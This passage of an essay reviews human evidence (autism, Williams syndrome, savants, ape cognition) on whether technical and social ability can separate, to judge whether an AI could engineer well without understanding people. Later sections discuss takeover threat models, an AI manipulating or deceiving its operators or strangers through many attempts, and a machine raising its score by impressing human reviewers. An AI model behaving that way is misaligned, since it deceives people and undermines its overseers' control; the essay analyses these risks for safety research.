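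The high compensators reported more anxiety, especially social anxiety, panic and general worry, although their parents did not report more anxiety in them. The difference in total anxiety narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only 55 young people provided the data. The result also does not show whether the compensating or the anxiety came first. Constant effort to compensate could make someone anxious, but an anxious teenager may also watch other people more closely and try harder to fit in.

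The way the researchers formed the groups raises a more basic doubt. They counted a score on the animations as low if it was at or below the median for typical young people of similar age and IQ. By that standard, at least half of typical teenagers have poor theory of mind. Four short animations also make an unreliable test. Some high compensators may have ordinary social understanding and have done badly on the day, which would explain why they behaved well with the observer. The high compensators also scored slightly better on the animations, though the difference could be due to chance. These problems probably inflate the number of compensators. They are less likely to explain why the high compensators had better executive functions, unless scores on the animations are unusually sensitive to a bad day.

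Livingston and others asked adults, including some with social difficulties but no diagnosis, to describe their strategies for coping socially. *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* distinguishes shallow from deep compensation. Shallow strategies, such as copying other people's gestures or preparing things to say, work in familiar settings but fail when something unexpected happens. In deep compensation, a person studies social information, often detail by detail, until they can work out what others think and adapt to new situations. Participants said their strategies helped them make friends, live independently and keep jobs. They also described exhaustion and poor mental health, and some thought that hiding their difficulties had delayed their diagnosis and support.

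Frith and Happé write that autistic people with good general abilities often acquire an explicit theory of mind late, through effortful learning, which is something close to deep compensation. A 2009 eye-tracking experiment in *Science* seemed to show how this differs from a more automatic theory of mind. The Transmitter's *Eye-tracking brings focus to 'theory of mind'* reports that adults with Asperger syndrome could predict a character's thoughts when they heard a story with the key clues, but did not do so automatically. In the experiment, participants watched a film in which a person had a false belief about where an object was. Non-autistic adults tended to look in advance at the place where she would mistakenly search, but autistic adults did not. However, later researchers have often failed to find this anticipatory looking even in non-autistic people, so the contrast may be less clear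 than it seemed.

A good score on a test with no time limit may not show whether a person answered by instinct, as others do, or by explicit reasoning. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* suggests measuring how long people take or giving them a second task at the same time. Someone who relies on explicit reasoning should slow down or make more mistakes when they also have to remember a list of numbers.

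Compensation is a problem for the AI safety proposals because it suggests that strong reasoning, with enough experience of people, can partly make up for weak intuitive understanding. The main drawbacks for people are the time and effort it takes, which matter most in live conversation and much less when someone has an afternoon to write a letter.

Studies of compensation mostly concern getting along with others rather than influencing them. Many autistic people say they dislike lying or find it difficult. According to an overview in The Psychologist, autistic children tend to assume that everyone is telling the truth and may be shocked to learn otherwise. No study described here measured whether adults who compensate well can also persuade or deceive, so it is unknown how far explicit reasoning can replace intuition in those skills.

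### Misunderstanding in both directions

Nearly every test so far measures how well autistic people understand characters, photographs and stories that non-autistic people made. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that this covers only half of the problem. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to see the other's point of view, but only the autistic person gets a diagnosis. He called this the double empathy problem.

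Unlike the usual account, the idea predicts that non-autistic people will be worse at reading autistic people than at reading one another. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out mental states by moving two triangles, producing animations much like those in the compensation study. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the mental state when an autistic person had moved the triangles. Autistic people's low scores on the usual animations may partly reflect the same mismatch, since non-autistic researchers designed them. The Eyes Test, which relies on a panel of judges, may have a similar problem.

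Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested communication directly by having people pass a story along a chain, each person telling it to the next. Their first experiment, published in 2020, used nine chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people passed on as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people did. In mixed chains, where autistic and non-autistic people alternated, more details were lost and people felt less rapport with one another, as Milton's account predicted. If autistic people simply had poor communication skills, the all-autistic chains should have done worst.

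A larger study by Crompton's team, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, only partly confirmed this. With 311 participants, the autistic and non-autistic chains again did equally well, but this time the mixed chains did as well as the others. People still tended to find it more pleasant to deal with someone like themselves. The first experiment had only three chains of each kind, so its mixed chains may well have lost more information by chance.

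The later result contradicts the idea that autistic people are poor communicators in general, but it also fails to support the specific claim that information gets lost between the two groups. However, retelling a story is an undemanding test, because a person can do well by listening, remembering and speaking clearly, without guessing at hidden motives. An argument, a negotiation or a first date might produce a different result. Double empathy remains a good explanation of why conversations between autistic and non-autistic people can feel awkward, though the evidence for it is stronger for liking and rapport than for the exchange of facts.

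If Milton is right, some of what looks like a lack of social ability is unfamiliarity with a particular group of people. A person could have excellent technical ability and good social understanding but still do badly on tests built around how most people express themselves. This weakens autism as an example of technical ability without social ability. Autistic people would still face practical difficulty, because most of the people they deal with are not autistic.

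### Williams syndrome

A child with Williams syndrome is missing about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Most people with the condition have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, but their abilities are very uneven. Many have a good vocabulary for their general level and are keen to talk to anyone, including strangers. They usually find spatial tasks, such as arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern, extremely hard. This looks like the reverse of the profile often associated with autism, and some researchers have treated the two conditions as a double dissociation.

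In 2017, Frederik Kamps and colleagues gave adults with Williams syndrome one task about how physical objects behave and another about what people think and want. They gave the same tasks to children of the same mental age. Relative to the children, the adults did significantly worse on the physical task than on the psychological one. A simple difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain this, since both groups took the same tasks. Kamps and colleagues concluded that knowledge of the physical world can be disrupted independently of knowledge of the social world.

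The word "spared" can mislead here. An adult who does as well as a typical child of the same mental age understands people better than their grasp of physics would suggest, but not as well as most adults do. The weakness in physics may also come from difficulty with spatial reasoning. Someone who cannot picture how several blocks fit together will struggle to predict which way a tower falls, even if they understand that unsupported things fall.

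People with Williams syndrome also have uneven social skills. In 1998, Helen Tager-Flusberg and colleagues gave adults with the condition an early version of the Eyes Test, which measures how well people read faces. These adults did better than adults of similar age, IQ and language with Prader-Willi syndrome, another genetic condition, and half of them scored within the range of typical adults. Two years later, Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan gave children with Williams syndrome false-belief tasks, which test whether a child can work out what somebody mistakenly believes. The children did no better than others with similar levels of disability.

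Baron-Cohen and colleagues predicted that some people would have remarkable empathy but serious difficulty understanding mechanisms, though they said no one had yet documented such a case. They noted that others had proposed Williams syndrome as an example and that this was disputed. Part of the dispute comes from confusing sociability with social skill. A child with Williams syndrome may greet a stranger warmly, ask personal questions and show real concern when someone is hurt, yet not notice that the stranger wants to leave or has bad intentions. Many adults with the condition badly want friends but struggle to keep them, and their trust in others leaves them open to exploitation.

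## Savant skills

An adult with an IQ of 60 may be able to name the weekday of any date in the twentieth century within a few seconds. This is a typical savant skill, narrow and far above the person's general ability. A few savants have skills that would stand out in any population. Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist, draws extremely detailed cityscapes from memory. Specialists call a savant "prodigious" only if the same skill would count as genius in someone without a disability (Treffert, 2014).

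About half of savants are autistic. Most of the others have another developmental condition, and a few acquired their skill after a brain injury.

### Prevalence and domains

In a 2009 study of 137 autistic people aged 11 to 55, Patricia Howlin and colleagues asked parents about outstanding skills and looked for unusually high scores on single parts of an IQ test. To count, a score had to be at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above the person's own average. By at least one of these measures, 28.5 percent had an exceptional skill. Many participants had only one of the two assessments, so the true share may have been higher.

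Other estimates range from 10 to 63 percent. The highest comes from *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014), which used a standard interview with the parents of 254 autistic people. Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka had used the same interview, also for 254 people, and found only 13 percent. Meilleur's team included skills that people had since lost, which explains little of the difference because only about 5 percent had lost all of theirs. The participants in Meilleur's study also had higher IQs, averaging 87 compared with 73.

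Parents may disagree about what is exceptional. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* describes a 2023 study of 76 children at specialist schools in Australia. Parents reported an exceptional skill in 53 percent of the children and teachers in 21 percent, and the two groups agreed about individual children barely more often than chance. A psychologist who reviewed the evidence found exceptional skills in 29 percent, but classed only 11 percent as having savant skills. The rest of the 29 percent had milder strengths.

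The largest sample is in Daniel and Menashe (2020), *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*. Parents reported that 712 of 2,744 autistic children, or 26 percent, had a skill above both the child's own general level and that of the population. This count left out memory, the most common savant skill in several other studies. An estimate that 10 to 30 percent of autistic people have savant skills therefore seems reasonable, depending on how strict the definition is.

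The next table compares the skills that parents reported to Meilleur's team with those in a 2012 study of 125 autistic children and young adults by Emily Bennett and Pamela Heaton:

| | Meilleur and colleagues | Bennett and Heaton |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 28% |
| Spatial skills | 32% | 9% |
| Reading | 22% | 10% |
| Drawing or art | 17% | 10% |
| Music | 17% | 10% |
| Arithmetic or mathematics | 17% | 15% |
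| Computers | not included | 9% |
| Mechanical skills | not included | 3% |

Calendar calculation, the savant skill researchers have studied most closely, is usually classed as a kind of arithmetic. Open-ended engineering is not among the usual savant skills. Mechanical skill comes closest, but it accounted for only four of Bennett and Heaton's 125 participants. The category is also loose, since it could include taking a clock apart and putting it back together, which is much easier than designing a new one.

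### Working out a weekday

Suppose a savant knows that 7 October 2026 is a Wednesday and wants the weekday of 4 December. After the 7th, October has 24 days left. Adding the 30 days of November and the first 4 of December gives 58. That is eight weeks and two days, so the answer is two days after Wednesday, which is Friday.

There are many shortcuts for working out the weekday of a date. September and December always begin on the same weekday, so anyone who knows that 4 September 2026 is a Friday can tell at once that 4 December is too. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so the same date falls one weekday later the next year, or two if there is a 29 February in between. That makes 4 December a Saturday in 2027 and a Monday in 2028.

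A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 possible calendars. They usually recur in a 28-year cycle, which breaks when a century year such as 2100 is not a leap year. The full sequence repeats every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks. Someone who has memorised the 14 calendars and knows which one applies to each year can name the weekday of any date without counting days.

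Some savants can answer questions about dates across a span of up to 40,000 years. This requires much less knowledge than it seems to, because the calendar repeats every 400 years. A person can work out with one division by 400 that the year 820,000 has the same calendar as the year 2000.

### How calendar savants do it

Savants usually cannot explain their method when researchers ask, according to Jarrett (2009) in *Calendar calculating savants with autism*. One exception is FC, the autistic subject of *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*. He said he thinks of the days as musical notes, from C for Monday to B for Sunday. He gave the right weekday for 18 of 20 dates between 1993 and 2031. His parents had not known he could do this, although he had been interested in calendars since he was six.

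*The structure of savant calendrical knowledge* (Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues, 2012) tested the memory of eight calendar savants, five of them autistic, to find out what they knew without asking them to explain it. The savants studied lists of eight dates and then recalled as many as they could. Without being told what the dates had in common, they remembered an average of 5.9 when all eight fell on the same weekday and 3.9 when the weekdays differed.

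In another experiment, the dates were 28 years apart, such as 6 August in 1913, 1941 and 1969. The savants remembered 6.3 of these, but only about 4 from lists with gaps of 11 or 17 years. Each half of every list fell on a single weekday, so working out the weekdays would not have given the 28-year list an advantage. Recall did not improve, however, when all the dates were Easter Sundays, which depend on the moon. The savants had apparently organised their knowledge around the calendar's regularities, even though few savants can state its rules.

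Calendar savants' response times also suggest that they use these regularities. They name the weekday of 1 November faster if they have just answered a question about 1 March, which falls on the same weekday. Someone who recalled each date separately would have no obvious reason to speed up.

Brain scans have not settled how much calendar savants rely on memory and how much on calculation. Heavey and colleagues cite one savant whose brain activity resembled that of people retrieving memories. In a 2009 study, Richard Cowan and Chris Frith scanned calendar savants and found activity in the parietal lobes during both date questions and mental arithmetic. This is consistent with calculation, but parts of the parietal lobes are active during many difficult tasks, and the comparison with arithmetic comes from a single person. A savant may also calculate an answer the first few hundred times and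 later remember it.

### Intelligence and practice

Calendar calculation is not completely independent of general ability. O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, studied ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the calendar's regularities. Accuracy, speed and the range of years they could cover were all closely related to scores on Digit Symbol, a timed test of copying the symbols paired with digits. With only ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker relationships, and the size of those it found is uncertain.

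People without a disability can learn the skill too. The mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway both had it, according to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that Cowan compared six savants with a mathematics professor who could also calculate dates. The professor was faster than five of them on twentieth-century dates and faster than all six on dates from 2079 to 2099.

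However, the professor struggled to name years with a particular feature, such as 1 March falling on a Wednesday. The more able savants could list many of them in order. The professor may have relied on a formula that turns a date into a weekday but is awkward to use in reverse, while the savants knew how the years were related.

Cowan also followed two boys, aged five and six, who could already calculate dates. Their calculations covered a span of fewer than ten years and took them more than ten seconds, so the adult savants' greater range and speed probably came from many years of practice. But Cowan did not think practice was the whole explanation, because it cannot explain why these two boys wanted to spend their time on calendars when few five-year-olds do.

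People can learn a basic version of calendar calculation, naming the weekday for a given date, with very little practice. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, taught volunteers three calendar rules online in about 35 minutes, using only dates in 2015. Afterwards, people with neither autism nor a savant skill got about three quarters of the answers right, compared with the one in seven they would get by guessing. The researchers had excluded participants who scored below chance or answered impossibly fast, which raised the average a little. The volunteers were still far from a savant's range and speed.

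### Competing explanations

Evidence suggests that calendar savants' skill does not come from an exceptional general memory. They remember lists of years better than other people do, but they are no better at remembering words. Experts in other fields also tend to have a good memory for their own subject, because new facts fit into what they already know. A savant's memory for dates may therefore be as much a result of the skill as a cause of it.

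Another idea is that autistic people notice details that others miss because they pay less attention to the whole. This style of thinking should help people copy patterns with coloured blocks, but the ten savants in O'Connor's study had unexceptional scores on that test. The savants in Heavey's study also made good use of the calendar's overall structure, which someone who saw only isolated details would miss.

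Meilleur and colleagues tested a related idea, that savant skills develop from unusually sharp perception. They gave 43 autistic people a harder version of the block task and a test of telling musical pitches apart. Among those with usable results, 57 percent did much better on at least one test than their IQ predicted, compared with 13 percent of non-autistic people. But people with a talent for drawing or spatial tasks were not significantly more likely to excel with the blocks. Musical talent appeared strongly related to skill at telling pitches apart, but the study was too small to tell whether the relationship was real.

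Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested that autistic people who are less interested in others have more time and attention for a special interest. If so, we would expect autistic savants to have more social difficulties than other autistic people. Hughes and colleagues compared 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill with 36 who did not, and found no difference in how the two groups described their social and communication skills. In Daniel and Menashe's much larger sample, the children with savant skills had slightly fewer social difficulties than the others, by about 0.1 standard deviations. A lack of interest in people could still help autistic people in general develop such skills, but neither study suggests that savants have worse social ability than other autistic people.

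Hughes's savants described themselves as more interested in systems and technical subjects, and as more sensitive to sights and sounds. They also scored higher on one of four scales of obsessional behaviour. That scale covers things like taking a long time to dress and believing in unlucky numbers, not hours spent on a skill, so the result gives little support to the idea that obsession drives savants to practise.

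These adults are also not typical of the savants in older research. They judged for themselves whether their skills exceeded those of the general population, and nobody tested those skills. The researchers recruited people who could complete long online questionnaires, and most of them had a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome. Only three of the 44 reported calendar calculation.

A strong interest in a subject with regular patterns, followed by years of practice, is probably the best general explanation for calendar skill. It fits the savants' knowledge of rules, their ordinary memory for words and the fact that other people can learn the skill. It works less well for skills that appear suddenly. Treffert describes a boy known as Mr Z, who developed mechanical skills at nine after a bullet wound to the left side of his brain left him mute, deaf and partly paralysed. Another boy began to calculate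 dates after surgeons removed the left half of his brain. These cases suggest that brain damage can sometimes release or redirect an ability, but they are rare, and reports seldom establish exactly what the person could do before the damage.

### From a narrow skill to broad invention

Savants show that someone can be outstanding at one mental task while most of their other abilities are weak. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because many IQ tests rely heavily on language, which can be difficult for autistic people. In Meilleur's sample, the average IQ was 87, but the people who took Raven's matrices, a nonverbal test, had an average equivalent to about 108. Some apparent savants may therefore have good reasoning ability that a standard IQ test misses.

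General ability also seems to help people develop savant skills. In Daniel and Menashe's study, autistic children with savant skills had an average IQ of 96, compared with 76 for those without. In Howlin's study, nobody whose parents reported an outstanding skill had a nonverbal IQ below 50. But parents may notice special skills more readily in children who can talk about them, and the Australian study found no relationship between special skills and intellectual disability.

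A rough calculation shows why people with low general ability are more likely to excel at a narrow skill than a broad one. If a skill has a loading of 0.3 on the general factor and scores follow bell curves, about one in 900 people with general ability equivalent to an IQ of 70 will be in the top 1 percent for that skill. If the loading is 0.8, like that of Raven's matrices, the share is below one in ten billion. Savants may not be part of this ordinary variation, and bell curves are unreliable that far from the average. But if inventing machinery relies on general ability as heavily as matrix puzzles do, calendar savants tell us little about whether someone could be brilliant at it and weak at nearly everything else.

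Calendar calculation is also unusually easy to learn alone, because the rules never change, every question has one right answer, and the learner can check that answer immediately against a printed calendar. Music and arithmetic are much larger subjects, but they also have stable rules that a person can absorb through practice. Mastering one set of rules is not enough to design a pump, because an engineer has to choose materials, weigh cost against reliability and anticipate faults that no previous pump has had.

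Savants are a poor human model for a machine that is excellent at engineering in general but does not understand people, because their exceptional skill covers only a small part of technical work and their social difficulties are part of a much wider disability. A calendar savant with an IQ of 60, for example, may find other people confusing, but will usually also have trouble with reading, planning and unfamiliar problems.

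## Which causes of the human pattern a machine would share

In people, technical and social ability are only loosely related, and in rare cases one is strong while the other is badly impaired. A machine could show the same pattern, but only where it shares the causes. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting the connections between simple units until the network does well on a large set of examples. A network has no genes or childhood, but it may still use the same processes to reason about both people and machinery, and a skill it learns for one purpose may help with another.

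### Genes and health

Illness, poor nutrition in childhood and genes that affect the whole brain can make technical and social scores correlate even if neither ability depends on the other. Nobody knows how much of the human correlation comes from such causes.

The nearest equivalents in a network are its size and the amount of computing power its developers use to train it. Larger networks usually do better at everything they are trained on. If developers trained a hundred networks of different sizes on a mixture of engineering problems and human conversation, the larger ones would probably do better at both, so the two sets of scores would correlate. But if the developers trained them only on circuit diagrams, the larger networks would be no better than the smaller ones at working out why a customer is annoyed.

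Good health can improve a child's social ability because nearly every child has people to learn from. Making a network larger cannot improve its social ability if it has no data about people. So to the extent that the human correlation between technical and social ability comes from genes and health, a machine with only technical ability is more likely than the correlation suggests.

### Skills that help each other grow

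In the earlier example of mutualism, a person's two abilities helped each other with a strength of 0.2, and both reached 12.5 instead of 10. Let those abilities be technical and social, and suppose a machine has the same technical limit, but its training contains so little about people that its social ability would reach only 1 alone. Its final levels are

technical = 10 + 0.2 × social

social = 1 + 0.2 × technical

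which gives about 10.6 and 3.1. Help from technical ability has tripled the machine's social ability, though it is still only a quarter of the person's. The machine also ends up 15 percent worse at technical work than the person, because it gets less help in return.

Because the growth equation multiplies the help by the current level of the ability that receives it, an ability that starts at exactly zero stays there, while one that starts just above zero grows to the full 3.1. This makes sense in ecology, where the equation comes from, because no amount of help can make an extinct species multiply, but it may not be true of skills. If it is, developers who wanted a machine to stay ignorant of people would have to remove almost every trace of people from its training. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this would be hard, since even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers.

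Technical and social skills can help each other develop in a network only if it is trained on both, just as children practise both every day. Mutualism therefore makes a machine with only technical ability less likely when the training data are mixed, but it matters little when the data are purely technical.

### Shared reasoning

An engineer choosing a gearbox has to keep several requirements in mind, compare possible designs and notice when a plan will fail. Someone working out how a rival will respond to an offer uses some of the same processes. A machine that was good at engineering would need similar processes, so shared reasoning is probably the cause of the human pattern most likely to carry over to machines.

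Yudkowsky argued for a close connection in an online conversation with Ngo on 5 and 8 September 2021. They mostly discussed whether a machine brilliant at science would also be able and inclined to take over the world, and manipulating people was one part of that. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one remark as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts.

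Yudkowsky remarked that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He had made this point years earlier to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate training for many subjects. Yudkowsky thought later systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had generalised even more than he had expected.

He also said that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to stone tools and to other people. He thought that someone who understood this would find it more plausible that an AI trained to prove theorems could also learn to make handaxes and manipulate humans. He compared building an AI that lacks these other abilities to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Driving red cars and driving blue cars have so much in common that training for one produces the other.

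The human evidence supports the remark about car design. Brain regions that predict how objects will fall overlap with regions that are active during many difficult tasks, and nobody has found a brain region dedicated to engineering. Yudkowsky also asked whether an AI could design advanced machinery the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised skills and no general ability to learn. He pointed out that no animal smelts iron, although iron claws would be useful. But he admitted that such comparisons are unreliable, because computers play chess and animals do not. Savants provide further support, since their skills are usually in subjects with fixed rules and rarely include open-ended invention.

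The comparison with red and blue cars fits people less well. Skill at driving a red car would correlate almost perfectly with skill at driving a blue one, and nobody loses one skill and keeps the other. But technical and social ability correlate only modestly, and they seem to separate in cases such as the patient BM and the autistic children who could lock a thief out but had trouble lying to him.

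However, Yudkowsky also made a weaker claim, that a system that had never driven a blue car might still be very close to being able to drive one. Compensation in autism is the best human evidence for this, although autistic people who compensate have spent years around other people. A machine could not work out by reasoning alone which remarks offend a stranger, just as a brilliant engineer could not deduce the rules of an unfamiliar language without hearing any of it.

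Shared reasoning therefore makes a machine with only technical ability less likely to arise and less likely to stay that way. If the machine were bad with people only because it lacked information about them, a user could change that by giving it a few thousand emails.

Yudkowsky also said that the mathematician John von Neumann's achievements were not those of a "hypernerd" who never formed opinions about politics. This is weak evidence about social ability, because von Neumann was one person and having political opinions is different from understanding people.

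### Social skills that evolved

Ngo replied that human brains "have been optimised very little for doing science". He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world, or at other things humans evolved to do. He also warned that people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. He also broadly agreed with the remark about science, but thought that people who didn't know what the abilities had in common would overestimate how far an AI could go in science without the other abilities.

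Ngo's reply is more convincing if evolution gave humans special social skills and did much less for their understanding of the physical world. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving young children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same 16 kinds of task. The children were two and a half, too young for school to have affected them much. In the physical tasks, participants had to follow a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two quantities or reach something with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow a person's gaze or work out what someone was trying and failing to do.

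| | Participants | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though chimpanzees were better at using the stick and combining quantities, and children were better at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks, the children got about twice as many right as either kind of ape. If humans simply had more general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Comparing the physical scores with the social scores means little, because the answers were easier to guess in some tasks than in others.

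Studies of other animals give some support to this interpretation. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* mentions similar results for bonobos. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found no general rise in intelligence or social skill from monkeys to apes, although apes have larger brains.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that comparisons like this one cannot show what evolution did. The apes, unlike the children, took the tests in cages. The children had also grown up with people who pointed things out to them every day, while most of the apes had lacked such contact early in life. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, so their ages did not overlap with the children's. In an earlier study that found children better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden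 objects, two of the eight apes had grown up in a human cultural environment. Those two did about as well as the children when Leavens compared them separately.

This is a serious objection. The cages alone probably do not explain Herrmann's result, because the caged chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks. But a barrier may matter more when success depends on interacting with the experimenter behind it. The experimenter was also always human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to understand a different species. The children's social advantage may therefore come partly from upbringing, and the study cannot show how much.

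On either explanation, the chimpanzees matched toddlers in physical skills but not in social skills. This supports Ngo's view that the two can develop separately, but only at a low level of ability. Keeping track of a hidden reward is much simpler than designing an engine, which no ape has done.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that humans went further than apes because children's early social skills let them learn language, mathematics and the use of tools from other people. A child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the abilities that distinguish humans from apes. If they are right, engineering depends on social ability both in human history and in every engineer's childhood, even though natural selection did little to prepare anyone for engineering.

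Yudkowsky suggested instead that social ability mattered because competition with other humans favoured people who could predict and outwit them. In his account, people could then turn this ability on themselves, and thinking about their own thinking made their intelligence more general. He emphasises scheming against others, while Herrmann's team emphasise learning from them, but both treat social thinking as an early step towards human technology. The toddler study does not test Yudkowsky's explanation, because none of its tasks involved outwitting anyone.

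A machine does not have to develop the same way. Ngo pointed out that each human must relearn nearly everything their parents knew, because genes can pass on very little of it. This puts great pressure on humans to be good at learning, including from one another. Developers can copy a trained network in full, so its successor would not need to be taught the same things.

A network begins training without the social skills that humans evolved over millions of years, which makes a machine with only technical ability more likely. But some dissociations between technical and social ability in people may arise because human brain systems are partly specialised. A network that learned about people and machinery with the same connections might have no separate social part for its developers to remove.

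### Early attention and experience

Human infants are surrounded by people who feed, carry and talk to them. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* says that early social interactions affect later social behaviour in other species too, but that humans learn to pick up more of the meaning in communicative signals than other animals usually do. As Karmiloff-Smith argued, a small early difference in attention to people can grow into a large one.

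A network's training data are its closest equivalent to childhood, and developers have much more control over them than any parent has over a child's experience. Developers could train a network entirely on simulated machinery and measurements of materials, so that, unlike every human engineer, it would have no early social experience. This makes a machine with technical but no social ability more likely than human development would suggest.

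However, if developers train the network on text that people wrote, that text will include more arguments, apologies, jokes and lies than anyone could read in a lifetime. Reading about these is different from taking part in them, but the network can learn from either. Removing novels and conversations would remove only some of this social information, because technical documents contain it too. An accident report may explain that an operator ignored an alarm because he thought it was faulty, and a manual has to anticipate what its reader will misunderstand.

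Early experience is therefore the human cause whose effect depends most on the developers' choices. A network trained on human writing has a modified form of that experience, which makes it less likely to develop technical ability without social ability.

### Relative and absolute weakness

A person can score very low on a human scale and still have a great deal of ability. If men average 178 centimetres in height with a standard deviation of 7, a man of 150 centimetres is four standard deviations below average. Hardly anyone is that short, but he has 84 percent of the average man's height. IQ-style scores only rank people and have no true zero. A person with a social score of 70 may still know that others have beliefs, guess what they want and sometimes deceive them.

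This limits what human dissociations can show about machines. They show that one ability can be much weaker than the other, but not how little social understanding an engineer can have. The people described earlier who had the most trouble working out what others believe were mostly young children or patients with brain damage, and nobody tested them on engineering. The Fields Medal winner did outstanding technical work, but his social difficulties may have been mild.

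The correlations can't show whether engineering requires a basic understanding of other people either, since everyone in those studies had lived among people since birth. Engineering might require that understanding in the way that a written test requires reading, but because nearly everyone has it, the data would look much the same either way.

A machine's social ability can also be weak only in comparison with its technical ability. A machine might be six standard deviations above the human average in technical ability and three above in social ability. The gap would be as large as that of the patient in the earlier example, who reasoned well but understood people badly, yet the machine would understand people better than all but about one person in 740. Human scales are unreliable at such extremes, but the example shows why an uneven profile is not enough to make a system safe.

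Even poor social skill may be enough to cause harm. People detect short lies only slightly better than chance, so a crude lie can work. A machine could also try many times. If each attempt to persuade a stranger has a 1 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance that at least one person will agree. The failures might alert somebody, but a machine that contacts strangers separately would be harder to notice than one that repeatedly tries to persuade its operator.

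Ngo raised the related possibility that training could produce an AI that spent 99 percent of its time on the technical problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. His answer is a good reason not to rely on the proportion of time for safety. But time spent is different from skill, and a system with no idea that its operators have beliefs might spend far more than 1 percent of its time on them and still fail to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal depends on that kind of ignorance, and the human evidence offers no clear example of it.

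### Engineering that involves people

How little an engineering machine could know about people also depends on what its owners want it to design. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed mathematical proof as the clearest case of a technical problem that doesn't involve people. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to understand or approve it. Yudkowsky thought a fairly shallow system might prove one very hard theorem by memorising many patterns and searching through a huge number of possible steps.

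Science is harder to separate from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky said that a scientific AI has to form hypotheses about reality and often has to plan experiments to distinguish between them. Ngo thought this was a matter of degree. An AI that studied particle collider results, for instance, would need much less knowledge of the world than one that ran a company. Yudkowsky agreed that analysing data someone else had collected might be less dangerous than doing active science, but he could not see how that ability alone could prevent a catastrophe.

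Much engineering resembles the collider example. A machine could improve the shape of a turbine blade or find a lighter material for a bridge without knowing that humans exist, if someone had specified the loads, costs and safety limits.

Designing a product for people requires some knowledge of them, but often only simple facts. A chair designer needs to know people's heights and weights, and a railway engineer can treat a crowd as a flow of moving objects. For other products, the designer has to consider what users believe. If an aircraft's autopilot can switch itself off, the pilot may think it is still on, so the designer has to foresee that false belief and add a warning. Foreseeing it is much the same problem as predicting where a man will look for keys that his daughter has moved without telling him.

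Designing against opponents also requires more social understanding in some cases than in others. The maker of a safe can test it against every available drill and cutting tool without considering who might use them. To protect a bank from fraud, a designer has to anticipate how a criminal might convince an employee that an urgent request came from the director. A system that could predict which messages would fool the employee would already have much of the knowledge needed to write them.

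Large projects also involve colleagues and clients. A client who asks for a faster lift may really want people to stop complaining about the wait, and a mirror in the lobby might solve that problem more cheaply. Human staff could deal with colleagues and clients and give the machine only the technical problem. Ngo similarly said that people could help less general AIs achieve more by filling in the gaps. But those people would have to be good at describing exactly what they wanted, because the machine could not infer what they had left out.

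Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could be good at designing molecular machines without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He did not know how to build such an AI and thought there were easier ways to get the same technical ability.

Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward such an AI would get during training from starting to model humans, compared with improving at its technical work. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power even though it had never helped their ancestors have children. Making handaxes and scheming against rivals did help, and the same genes later made nuclear power possible. Ngo replied that this happened only because each generation of humans had to learn so much from scratch.

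Ngo's question is still useful, because the answer varies between tasks and depends partly on how developers train the machine. Suppose a machine is trained to design pumps. If an automatic test scores each pump on the water it moves and the power it uses, knowing about people does not raise the machine's score. If human reviewers score the pump from a written proposal, the machine can raise its score by learning which drawings and explanations impress them.

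## Language models measured with the same methods

Language models can take many of the same written tests as people. Researchers have looked for a general factor in the models' scores, compared different kinds of social skill, and disabled parts of the models much as a stroke disables part of a brain. Unlike the pump-designing machine, all of these models had plenty of information about people, because developers trained them to predict text that people wrote.

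### A general factor across models

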